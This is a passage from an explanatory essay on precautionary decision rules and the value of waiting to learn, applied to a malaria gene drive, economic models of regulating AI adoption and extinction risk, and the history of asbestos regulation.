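Sunstein criticises strong precaution but accepts a narrower kind. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he holds that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later. It also matters whether people know the probabilities or face uncertainty.

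The first reason keeps expected value as the rule but corrects how people use it. An official may count only the direct deaths from a disaster and leave out the panic, economic collapse and loss of trust that would follow. If these effects doubled the loss in the ministry's table to 20,000, the expected value of release at a 0.5% chance of danger would fall from 49.5 to −0.5, and without a trial the ministry should hold back, but only by a small margin. Once the ministry has counted the whole loss at the right probability, this reason gives it no further ground for caution.

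The principle is also limited to catastrophes, so it has nothing to offer on a technology that might raise the rate of skin rashes. Nor does it settle a case where both choices could end in catastrophe. A government deciding whether to cool the planet with reflective particles may fear a sudden end to the programme as well as the warming it would have prevented, and it has to compare the two. (Lauren Hartzell-Nichols later gave the name "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle" to a different rule, with eight conditions for deciding when a threat is catastrophic, how much people must know about it and which precautions are appropriate.)

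In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a stricter rule: the decision-maker should reject any option that has any chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. The decision-maker then needs another rule to choose among the remaining options. With a floor of −1,000, the ministry rejects release and, if it then goes by expected value, chooses the trial over holding back. With a floor of −40 it must also reject the trial, and with a floor of −20,000 it keeps all three options.

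The words "any chance at all" cause more trouble than the floor. Read literally, the rule forbids a full release with a one in a trillion chance of disaster, even if it would save a million lives. It also forbids holding back if there is some minute chance that malaria becomes untreatable and kills more than a million people whom the technology would have saved. The rule could therefore leave the ministry with no options. A minimum probability, such as 1 in a million, would solve this, but it would forbid an option with a 1.1 in a million chance of disaster and allow an otherwise identical one with a 0.9 in a million chance.

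Peterson gave up on precaution as a decision rule. In 2006 he claimed to have proved that every serious version of the principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. The conflict is easy to see in his earlier rule. Most people would agree that a large enough benefit is worth a small enough chance of disaster, but under his rule no benefit, however large, justifies any chance above zero.

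The economist Alan Randall replied that Peterson's proof assumes too much. It requires decision-makers who can list every outcome, rank them all and say which are more likely. Those are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, and precaution is meant for cases where they don't hold. This is a fair defence of precaution under ignorance, but it doesn't justify an absolute ban when rough probabilities are available, as they often are.

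### Ruin and repeated risks

A gambler can win back half his money, but not if he has lost all of it and has nothing left to bet. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), bases its version of the principle on this difference. It argues for reserving precaution for harm that could destroy a whole system, such as humanity or life on Earth, and leaving everything else to ordinary risk management.

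Their first argument is that small risks accumulate when repeated. The chance of surviving a 1% risk of ruin 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of ruin. A risk of 1 in 10,000 taken 10,000 times gives about the same result. If people go on taking such risks forever, ruin becomes practically certain, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

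That conclusion goes too far, because ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking risks and those risks don't shrink fast enough. If people learn from each release and the risk halves every time, from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.25%, the total never reaches 2%, however long they continue. Someone making a single decision also faces only the risk of that decision, not the combined risk of a hundred.

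But governments do approve many technologies, and an official who judges each one separately may accept a total risk that nobody would have chosen. A society that expects to make 100 such decisions, and wants less than a 10% chance of ruin from all of them together, can't accept a risk of more than about 1 in 950 from each. The repetition argument is most useful for setting such limits.

The second argument is that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This reasoning can't help the ministry choose if holding back also carries some tiny chance of ruin, because both options then have an infinite expected loss, even if the chance is 90% for one and one in a trillion for the other. By the same reasoning, a technology that would prevent some other kind of ruin, such as a defence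 against a large asteroid, would have an infinite benefit.

Assigning a very large but finite value to the loss gives nearly as much protection without these problems. If the ministry puts the loss at a billion units instead of 10,000 and the benefit stays at 100, release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 10 million. The ministry can still prefer a smaller chance of ruin to a larger one.

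Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about scientific models is a reason for more caution, although sceptics usually cite it as a reason for less. Suppose a model predicts damage of 10, with a typical error of 5, and ruin begins at 30. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 30,000. If the typical error is actually 10, the chance rises to about 1 in 44, even though the prediction hasn't changed. The argument works well for greenhouse gases, where scientists know a mechanism for severe damage. Without a known mechanism, nobody can say where ruin begins or whether it is possible, and poor understanding would count equally against every new technology.

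### Spreading harm and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues decide which technologies threaten ruin by asking whether the harm stays in one place or spreads. A car crash doesn't cause other people to crash, but a financial crisis can move from bank to bank. They compare harm that stays in one place to weight and harm that spreads to wealth, since no one weighs as much as ten average adults but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. They argue that harm in a tightly connected system behaves like wealth, so one event can do more damage than all the others combined.

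By this test, they leave nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, at least in small amounts, because even a meltdown does most of its damage locally. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops. These crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. The crops also grow as single varieties over huge areas, and in 2014 they made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, while an engineered one can reach much of the food supply before anyone notices a fault.

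One reply is that farmers have grown these crops on a large scale since 1996. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no convincing evidence that food from them was riskier to eat than other food. Taleb and colleagues would compare this record to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They have a point about slow or rare harms, which two decades might not reveal, but the record is strong evidence against common, quick harms.

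Another reply is that the danger comes largely from planting one variety everywhere, whether or not it is genetically engineered. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, but those potatoes weren't engineered. They answer that traditional crops have at least been through a long process of selection. The potato as a species had, but that didn't save the variety the Irish depended on.

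Genetic engineering is also too broad a category for the test. Maize can hardly survive without farmers, whereas oilseed rape grows wild along roadsides. StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells in 2000. Recalling the food was slow and expensive for companies, but the maize didn't spread out of control, and by 2008 officials no longer thought it worth testing grain for traces.

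Taleb and colleagues call the argument that modified crops could relieve hunger a red herring. They say hunger comes from bad policies, such as turning 40% of America's maize into ethanol. They suggest vitamin supplements in food as an alternative to "golden rice", which is engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A. If supplements reach the same children, golden rice adds little benefit, but whether they do is a question of fact. If some children go blind or die without the rice, the decision should take those losses into account.

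Their verdict on crops seems wrong, or at least much too sweeping, but the distinction between local and spreading harm is still useful. It has to be combined with the question of whether the harm could destroy the whole system. A self-sustaining gene drive spreads, but the loss of a mosquito species, or even a new disease carried by its replacement, wouldn't end human life. A mirror-image bacterium might both spread and attack most of what people depend on.

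### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Every option carries some such risk. Releasing the gene drive might damage an ecosystem, a ban might let thousands of people die of malaria, and a trial could cause some of each harm. The principle forbids all three, so it leaves the official paralysed. People rarely notice this because they look at one risk and neglect the others.

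The objection succeeds against the strong principle as Sunstein states it. Randall replies that few people defend that principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are often unequal. For example, a government that restricts a chemical with good substitutes isn't trading one catastrophe for another. Malaria is a harder case because the harm of inaction is large and well documented.

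Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, replies in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that people must apply precaution "in the round". Someone who stays at home for fear of traffic isn't being cautious, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. This removes the paralysis, but only by having the cautious person compare the risks on both sides. Read accepts that the comparison involves some calculation, though he thinks it rests more on rules of thumb and values. This brings him much closer to Sunstein's position than his tone suggests.

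The philosopher Daniel Steel treats a precautionary rule as a sentence with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how much must be known about it, and what precaution should follow. His consistency requirement is that a rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends. The rule "stop any policy that could plausibly kill thousands of people" fails this requirement. It forbids the gene drive, which might open the way for another disease-carrying insect, but it also forbids a ban on the drive, which could plausibly leave thousands to die of malaria. Anyone who wants a usable rule has to fill in the blanks differently.

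The ministry could do that in more than one way. It could demand evidence from the field rather than mere plausibility. At present that would leave no grounds for a ban, because the drive has never been outside a cage. Or it could count only deaths that would continue whatever a later government decided. The rule would then forbid the drive but not the ban, which a government can lift. Both versions are consistent, but they give opposite answers. Steel's requirement excludes self-contradictory rules, but the choice among the rest depends on how much safety the ministry wants, which he says it should decide first.

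Requiring threats to be credible prevents a different kind of paralysis. If mere possibility were enough, anyone could block a policy by imagining a disaster, and someone else could block the alternative in the same way. Wolfgang van den Daele and colleagues (1997), whom Beyleveld and Brownsword cite, sorted the risks of modified crops into three groups. Probabilistic risks are supported by both theory and evidence, as when a new protein resists digestion and may therefore cause allergies. Hypothetical risks, such as the transfer of antibiotic resistance from a crop to gut bacteria, fit accepted theory but lack evidence. Speculative risks have neither theory nor evidence behind them. A regulator can take precautions against the first two groups and ignore the third without being reckless.

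Beyleveld and Brownsword are less strict, and think a logical possibility may sometimes be enough, depending on the kind of uncertainty. It is hard to see how a regulator could apply that standard fairly, since it is also logically possible that the banned technology would have prevented the disaster.

Sunstein adds that if defenders weaken the principle enough to avoid paralysis, it becomes trivial, because everyone already agrees that certainty isn't required before acting. Steel disagrees, arguing that even the weak principle rules out any method that leads to inaction whenever evidence is incomplete, including a cost-benefit analysis that requires reliable probabilities. The history of asbestos supports his view, since people did use the lack of final proof as a reason to wait.

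### Where each rule belongs

Officials can misuse these rules by applying every one and then adopting the one that gives the result they want. They can prevent this by choosing the rule and listing the options and outcomes before anyone calculates the results.

| Rule | When it is defensible | What abuse looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Rough probabilities exist, and the table includes every serious loss | Inventing a precise percentage to hide ignorance |
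| Maximin | Gardiner's four conditions hold | Imagining the worst case for release but not for delay |
| Minimax regret | The odds are unknown, but people can measure the outcomes on one scale | Adding or removing an option to change the winner |
| Sunstein's catastrophe rule | People are overlooking a remote or distant disaster | Calling any serious loss a catastrophe |
| Peterson's floor | Officials fix the floor, and a minimum probability, in advance | Setting the floor just above the worst outcome of a disliked option |
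| Ruin | A known mechanism could destroy the whole system | Treating everything that spreads as a threat to survival |

For the gene drive, expected value seems the best of these rules, as long as the ministry tries a range of numbers. Suppose the drive would save 2,900 people a year in Uganda for ten years, or 29,000 in all, and the worst case would kill a million. Release is then worthwhile if the chance of the worst case is below about 2.8%. If the drive saved only a fifth as many people, the limit would be about 0.6%. If the chance were 2 in 1,000, the worst case would have to kill more than 14 million people to outweigh the original 29,000 lives saved. An opponent who accepts that chance has to explain how a mosquito's disappearance could kill that many people, or why other losses, including losses in countries that never agreed to the release, should count for as much.

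## Working out what waiting is worth

A ministry that holds a gene drive back this year can still release it next year, but once it releases the drive, it may never be able to reverse that decision. Comparing release with a ban as if both were final leaves out this difference. Economists have a method for including it, and doing so sometimes reverses the conclusion about whether to release.

### The value of keeping a choice open

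Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. They found that in some important cases the uncertainty lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy restricts the activity. This holds even if the decision-maker isn't timid and cares only about expected value, provided that she doesn't know how the project will turn out, can't undo it, and may learn more by waiting.

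Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is benign, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, a full release causes a permanent loss of 100. The ministry can release it now, wait a period, or run a pilot at a tenth of full scale that reveals whether the technology is dangerous, then release it fully only if it is benign.

| Choice | If benign | If dangerous | Expected value |
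|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot, if harm scales with size | 11 | −10 | 8.9 |
| Pilot, if any release can do the whole harm | 11 | −100 | −0.1 |

Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. If the ministry waits and learns the truth, it releases the technology only if it is benign, and can expect 0.9 × 10, or 9. If it waits and learns nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 9 − 10, or −1, so it never releases and gets zero.

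By waiting, the ministry gives up one period's benefit, an expected 9, and avoids an expected harm of 10. The two would be equal if the chance of danger were 1 in 11. Below that, the ministry should release the technology at once, even though waiting would reveal whether it is dangerous. A ministry that ignored the prospect of learning would release the technology at any chance up to 1 in 6 and ban it above that. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to delay a technology the ministry would otherwise release if the chance is between 1 in 11 and 1 in 6, and one it would otherwise ban if the chance is higher.

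Advocates of precaution mention the second change less often. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Preserving the forest for now and deciding later is at least as good as promising to preserve it for ever, because the government can still choose to preserve it. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban on any technology that people may come to understand better.

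Economists use "quasi-option value" for two different quantities, which has caused some confusion. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the amount that learning adds to the value of holding back. In the example, holding back is worth 9 with learning and 0 without, so the quasi-option value is 9. A ministry that has ignored learning can correct its mistake by subtracting this 9 from the value of immediate release, which falls from 8 to −1, below the 0 it assigned to holding back. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, likewise treats it as the value of learning if the choice has been kept open. The OECD chapter instead subtracts the value of the best immediate commitment from the value of waiting, which gives 9 − 8, or 1.

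The first figure is never negative, so it is not enough on its own to establish that waiting is right. If the benign technology yielded 12 a period instead of 10, learning would still be worth 10 to a ministry that held back, but releasing it now would be worth 11.6 and waiting only 10.8. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Arrow and Fisher had already made the same point, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project and one then weighs those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

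Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea. Under it, regulators should be willing to pay something to keep the power to prevent an irreversible loss when they are unsure how likely it is or when it would come. In the example, a study that reveals the truth during the first period is worth buying for anything up to 1. At a price of 2, the ministry should skip the study and release. A regulator who invokes the principle should therefore be able to say what losses the delay will cause and what she expects to learn from it.

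She should also check whether the principle applies to the other option. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gases may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better climate science. But the warming that builds up during the wait may also be permanent, and the OECD chapter includes both losses in the same calculation.

### What a delay has to deliver

The example assumes that waiting shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose instead that a test never raises a false alarm but catches only nine dangerous technologies in ten. Waiting is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100, or 8, the same as release now. If the test catches only half of them, waiting is worth 4. Even a fairly good test may not justify the delay, especially when waiting would have only a small advantage with a perfect test.

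Waiting can also be worthwhile if someone uses the time to make the technology safer. If engineers cut the chance of danger from 10% to 1% during the first period, waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, even though nobody has found out whether the original design was dangerous.

Somebody also has to reopen the question. If the ministry reconsiders with probability *r* once the answer is in, and otherwise leaves the ban in place, waiting is worth 9*r*. It beats immediate release only if *r* is above 8/9, or about 89%. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. Many of those rules may not have needed updating, so the figure doesn't measure how often a ban remains after the reason for it has gone. But it makes 89% look optimistic for a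 ban with no review date.

How people get the knowledge matters more than when they get it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent learning", which people can do without going ahead with the project, from "dependent learning", which requires them to go ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling any trees. An oil company usually has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay covers independent learning. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when people can learn only by developing, but they think independent learning is often more relevant to environmental harm.

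How much development is enough depends on how much a small trial reveals for its size. The pilot in the table is only a tenth of full scale but reveals everything, so it is worth 8.9, nearly as much as free knowledge. If a tenth-scale pilot had only a one in ten chance of exposing a dangerous technology, it would be worth less than 1, because the ministry would still take nearly the whole risk in the second period.

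Pilots also have to be small in their effects. If a release of any size can cause the full harm, the pilot is worth −0.1, and the ministry would do better to release everything at once, which is worth 8. Both options carry the same expected harm of 10, but the pilot gives up most of the first period's benefit. If the harm were 200 instead of 100, full release would be worth −2, and the ministry should do neither.

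Few cases are that extreme. Suppose a dangerous technology has a chance *e* of escaping from the pilot and doing the full harm, and otherwise does a tenth of that harm. The pilot is then worth 8.9 − 9*e*, which is more than immediate release is worth if *e* is below 10%. For a field trial of a gene drive on an island, the first question is therefore how likely the drive is to escape, and the number of mosquitoes comes after that.

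There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents would have paid far more if they could first have spent a year learning whether the improvement was worth having. The implied value of that chance to learn was over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. We can infer little about mosquitoes or AI from either result, but the Costa Rican study is a good reason to check the basic estimates of benefit and harm before refining the option value.

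### The case for learning by use

Aaron Wildavsky thought that demands for advance knowledge would leave people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means being able to cope with dangers once they appear. Anticipation is efficient if the predictions are good. If they are poor, a society spends its money on dangers that never arrive and has little left to deal with real ones.

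Suppose a country faces twenty equally likely and equally harmful hazards, exactly one of which will strike. It can afford either to prevent one of them completely or to build hospitals that halve the harm from any of them. Prevention removes 5% of the expected harm and the hospitals remove 50%. If officials knew which hazard was coming, prevention would remove all of it. Wildavsky's argument is strong for the many dangers that nobody can predict and whose harm doctors, engineers and savings can reduce. It is weaker when the harm is the extinction of a species or the death of a whole population, because hospitals could not halve that harm.

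He also thought that people discover most dangers, and most remedies, by trying things. Thierer quotes his remark that anyone who must know how an action will turn out before taking it can't act at all. He was right about harms no one has thought of, since a reviewer can't test for something missing from her list. But his argument assumes that each error is small enough to survive, and that people will notice it and learn from it.

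The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. He wants to protect people's freedom to innovate while expecting them to plan for side effects. He argues that regulators should judge risks by the available science instead of public alarm, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. The proportionality test would allow strict controls on a technology that could do vast harm. But the principle works only if the evidence needed to justify a restriction arrives while the restriction would still help.

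An opponent who has to prove ecological harm from a self-sustaining gene drive would need field evidence, and the release that supplies it may also cause the harm. Under More's principle, the opponent can still cite laboratory evidence about how the drive spreads. If regulators refuse to count such evidence, they cannot use the principle to stop a technology before its first irreversible release.

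"Permissionless innovation" is Thierer's preferred name for much the same idea. Under it, people may try new technologies and business models by default, and the law restricts an innovation only after somebody proves it harmful. When things go wrong, the remedies are lawsuits, consumer protection and product recalls by agencies. He quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who called mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". The approach depends on mistakes being correctable. A recall works only if people can withdraw the product, and a lawsuit can compensate victims only if they survive and the defendant can pay for the damage.

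Thierer knows this, and makes an exception. He writes that the strictest controls may be appropriate where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threatening to life and limb, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. If irreversibility alone is enough, a gene drive qualifies, and so perhaps does any AI model with published weights. If the harm must also be probable and immediate, hardly any new technology would qualify before its release. His "or" before the last item favours the reading that one quality is enough, although he also wants critics to prove their case by weighing costs and benefits.

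The two sides disagree less about most software than you would expect from their slogans. Advocates of precaution have little reason to object to releasing a photo-editing program and fixing its faults later, and Thierer doesn't want anyone to learn about autonomous weapons by trial and error. They disagree about the cases in between, where people are unsure whether they could correct an error.

### When news comes with time, and when it comes only from use

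Economists have recently built formal models of this disagreement, mostly with AI in mind. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that improves faster than the old one and can be adopted by any sector, but may cause a disaster. In its numerical example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. Half the sectors then using the technology can't switch back to the old one, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

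People learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none will come, so the initial 20% chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman show that society should adopt the new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and should speed up only once it is fairly sure that none is coming. They set the old technology's growth at 2% a year, the discount rate at 4%, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

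Odd as it seems, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth makes the technology more capable and therefore more damaging if it goes wrong. Growth also offsets discounting, so the distant future weighs more. If a sector can never stop using the technology, each unit of initial yearly damage adds up to about 71 units in present value when damage grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 when it grows at 3.8%. The benefits of safe adoption grow in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, whereas a sector that can't switch back suffers the damage permanently.

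The slowdown doesn't affect every sector. On their formula, the faster technology should enter its first sector sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its lead over the old technology grows more quickly. The riskiest sectors should wait longer. Both technologies also start at the same quality in the example, so early delay gives up almost no benefit. The case for early use would be stronger if the new technology were already much better on its first day. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that the values of the important parameters are hugely uncertain.

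They also assume that news arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so with no adoption people learn nothing however long they wait.

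Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 30 per period, and nobody discounts the future. Gans's set-up then gives the following choices for the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | If people can withdraw it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 25% | Adopt fully | Adopt in three-quarters of the economy |
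| 40% | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |

When the chance of harm is 40%, full adoption has an expected loss of 2 in the first period, since 10 − 0.4 × 30 is −2. But adopting reveals whether the technology is safe, and the 60% chance that it is safe is worth an expected 6 in the second period. A planner who can withdraw the technology should therefore adopt it and accept the first-period loss in exchange for the information. If she can't withdraw it, adopting would also commit her to a 40% chance of losing another 20, so she should not adopt it.

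In Gans's reversible case, the harm stops when people stop using the technology, so the first column seems to support Wildavsky only for technologies like that. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice might be one. Fable 5 partly fits, because Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours but could not retrieve the code it had already written for users. A gene drive is closer to the second column, but it doesn't quite fit there either, because Gans assumes that damage stays in proportion to the initial adoption, whereas a drive released in one district could eventually affect a continent.

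So the advice to wait assumes that people can learn about a technology's risks before it is widely used, while the advice to hurry assumes that they learn by using it. Usually they can do some of both. A company can hire people to attack an AI model before release, but millions of customers will still find some uses that the testers missed. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, or may raise the risk. A regulator could usefully list the open questions about a technology and mark which ones a laboratory could answer.

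### Testing first when the developer is hopeful

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". A regulator may accept that and still worry that he expects learning this way to do little harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds this worry into a model in which the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm to other people, and the regulator can't observe exactly what the developer believes.

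The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose society expects a system to do 10 units of harm, while its developer sincerely expects 2 and would earn 5 from releasing it. If the government charges him for whatever harm occurs, he expects to pay 2, so he releases it. The government could stop him by multiplying the charge by five, but it would need to know how optimistic he was. The same charge would block good products from a more realistic developer. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such taxes generally fail.

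They propose that the regulator decide in two steps. First, it either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it either allows the full release or orders the system's withdrawal, depending on the results. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, because the regulator never needs to know what the developer believes.

The test also has to reveal something. In their model, the chance of getting an answer rises steeply with the first few users and more slowly after that, at a rate set by a parameter *α*. If a test on a million users would be certain to reveal the truth, a test on 10,000 succeeds 10% of the time when *α* is 0.5 and 63% of the time when *α* is 0.1. Some uncertainty remains even after a successful test, since short-run effects may differ from long-run ones.

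The model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives courts a larger role. In it, people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and making its owners liable for the damage often works better than restricting them beforehand. A ban can also stop researchers from improving a leading technology enough for its benefits to exceed its harms. But Gans gives everyone the same initial estimate of the danger, so the model does not test how well liability works when developers are privately more optimistic than others. He also assumes that two rounds of improvement could make up for any harm. If the harm could bankrupt the developer many times over, or leave no court in which to sue him, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect.

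The plan of Guerreiro and colleagues has a limit too, because it relies on harm to others in the test being proportional to the number of users. A trial on 1% of the population then does about 1% of the damage, so testing does little harm and withdrawal works. This is the contained pilot, worth 8.9 in the earlier example. If one test user could release a virus, or one test mosquito could start a population collapse, following their rule would mean running the pilot worth −0.1. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a limited test, but it was one only if a few selected users could do only a little harm.

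### Growth against the risk of extinction

No one can learn from a test that kills everybody. The economist Charles Jones studied this case in 2023, in a model that Acemoglu and Lensman describe. In the model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a small chance of human extinction, and people learn nothing more about the danger as they go. Whether they should use AI depends mainly on how much satisfaction, or utility, they would get from becoming very rich, and on whether that utility has an upper limit.

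Some invented numbers show why. Suppose life at today's standard of living is worth 6 and extinction is worth 0. On one view, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.7, without limit. On another, the first doubling adds 0.5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so life can never be worth more than 7. On both views, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is the increase in life's value divided by its new value.

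| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk if utility has no limit | Highest acceptable risk if utility has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |

A person with the first kind of utility would accept a risk close to 100% for a large enough fortune, while a person with the second would never accept a risk above 1 in 7. They could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much risk to accept, and no laboratory test would settle the disagreement. The second view seems more believable, since it is hard to think of anything money could buy that would justify a 54% chance of killing everyone.

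Even 1 in 7 is far too high a risk to recommend in practice. The calculation assumes that people who refuse the gamble stay at today's standard of living forever. If they would get just as rich a century later without it, the gamble gains them only a century of extra wealth, and the acceptable risk falls sharply. But AI might also lengthen lives, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods. If people lived 50% longer at the same quality of life, a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a risk of up to 42% under the second kind of utility. Anyone who quotes a number from this kind of model should say which of these benefits it includes.

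Acemoglu and Lensman also discuss a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk first rises as people consume more, then falls once society devotes enough research to protection. Growth eventually helps fund safety, much as Wildavsky hoped. But society has to survive the dangerous period first, so the model gives no general reason to hurry. It suggests that a pause is worth more if researchers use it to work on protection than if they only wait for more information.

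### How long to wait for the mosquito

The earlier figures for Uganda were based on the assumptions that a gene drive would save 2,900 lives a year and that the worst case would kill a million people. Suppose a one-year study could settle whether the worst case would happen. If the chance of the worst case is 0.2%, waiting for the study prevents 2,000 expected deaths but leads to about 2,900 through delay, so the ministry shouldn't wait. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 0.29%. At 1%, the ministry should wait up to about three and a half years for the answer. If the study were less reliable, the longest worthwhile wait would be shorter.

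These sums apply only once a drive is ready to release. Target Malaria doesn't expect field trials before about 2030, so a study finished by then causes no deaths through delay. Ecologists can use those years to find out what eats the target mosquitoes, which plants they pollinate and which other insects might replace them, all without a release. Cage experiments can show how quickly resistance appears. Only a release in the field can show how a drive behaves across thousands of villages, and a government that releases one to find out should not call it a trial unless it has a way to stop the drive.

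An overconfident ministry will skip the ecological work because it expects to learn everything from the release, while a frightened one will finish the work, get a reassuring result and order another study. If the drive would work as assumed, each year spent on that second study means up to 2,900 deaths that the drive would have prevented. Before ordering the study, the ministry should write down which result would lead it to approve the release.

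## Checking caution and confidence against past cases

A ministry that has estimated the harms and chosen a rule can still ask how well cautious and confident governments have done in the past. Advocates of precaution usually cite asbestos, which governments left on sale long after people warned about it. Their opponents cite nuclear power stations, which governments closed out of fear, and a vitamin-enriched rice that hardly anyone has been allowed to grow.

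### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the largest collection of mistaken releases. The first volume, from 2001, contains 14 case studies, and according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, the second adds 20. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the editors of the first volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it.

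*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, dates that warning to 1898, less than 20 years after large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said the nine people he had worked with in one room had all died. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry didn't recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

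American and Canadian insurers had stopped covering asbestos workers by 1918. In 1930 the first health study of asbestos workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but only for parts of the manufacturing process, and brought only two prosecutions before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among long-serving workers at one factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, sometimes in people exposed for only months. Britain's full ban took effect in 1999, more than a century after Deane's 1898 report.

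Gee and Greenberg expect asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over about 35 years. The delay in banning it must account for fewer. They cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands by 2030, or about 1,200 for each year of delay, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. A consultant produced these figures for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a high number. Even a quarter as many victims would have been a heavy toll for waiting, because substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s and for some much earlier.

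Asbestos also had benefits. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and a writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Its editors greatly underestimated the disease asbestos caused, and they assumed that asbestos was often irreplaceable, which was a question for engineers.

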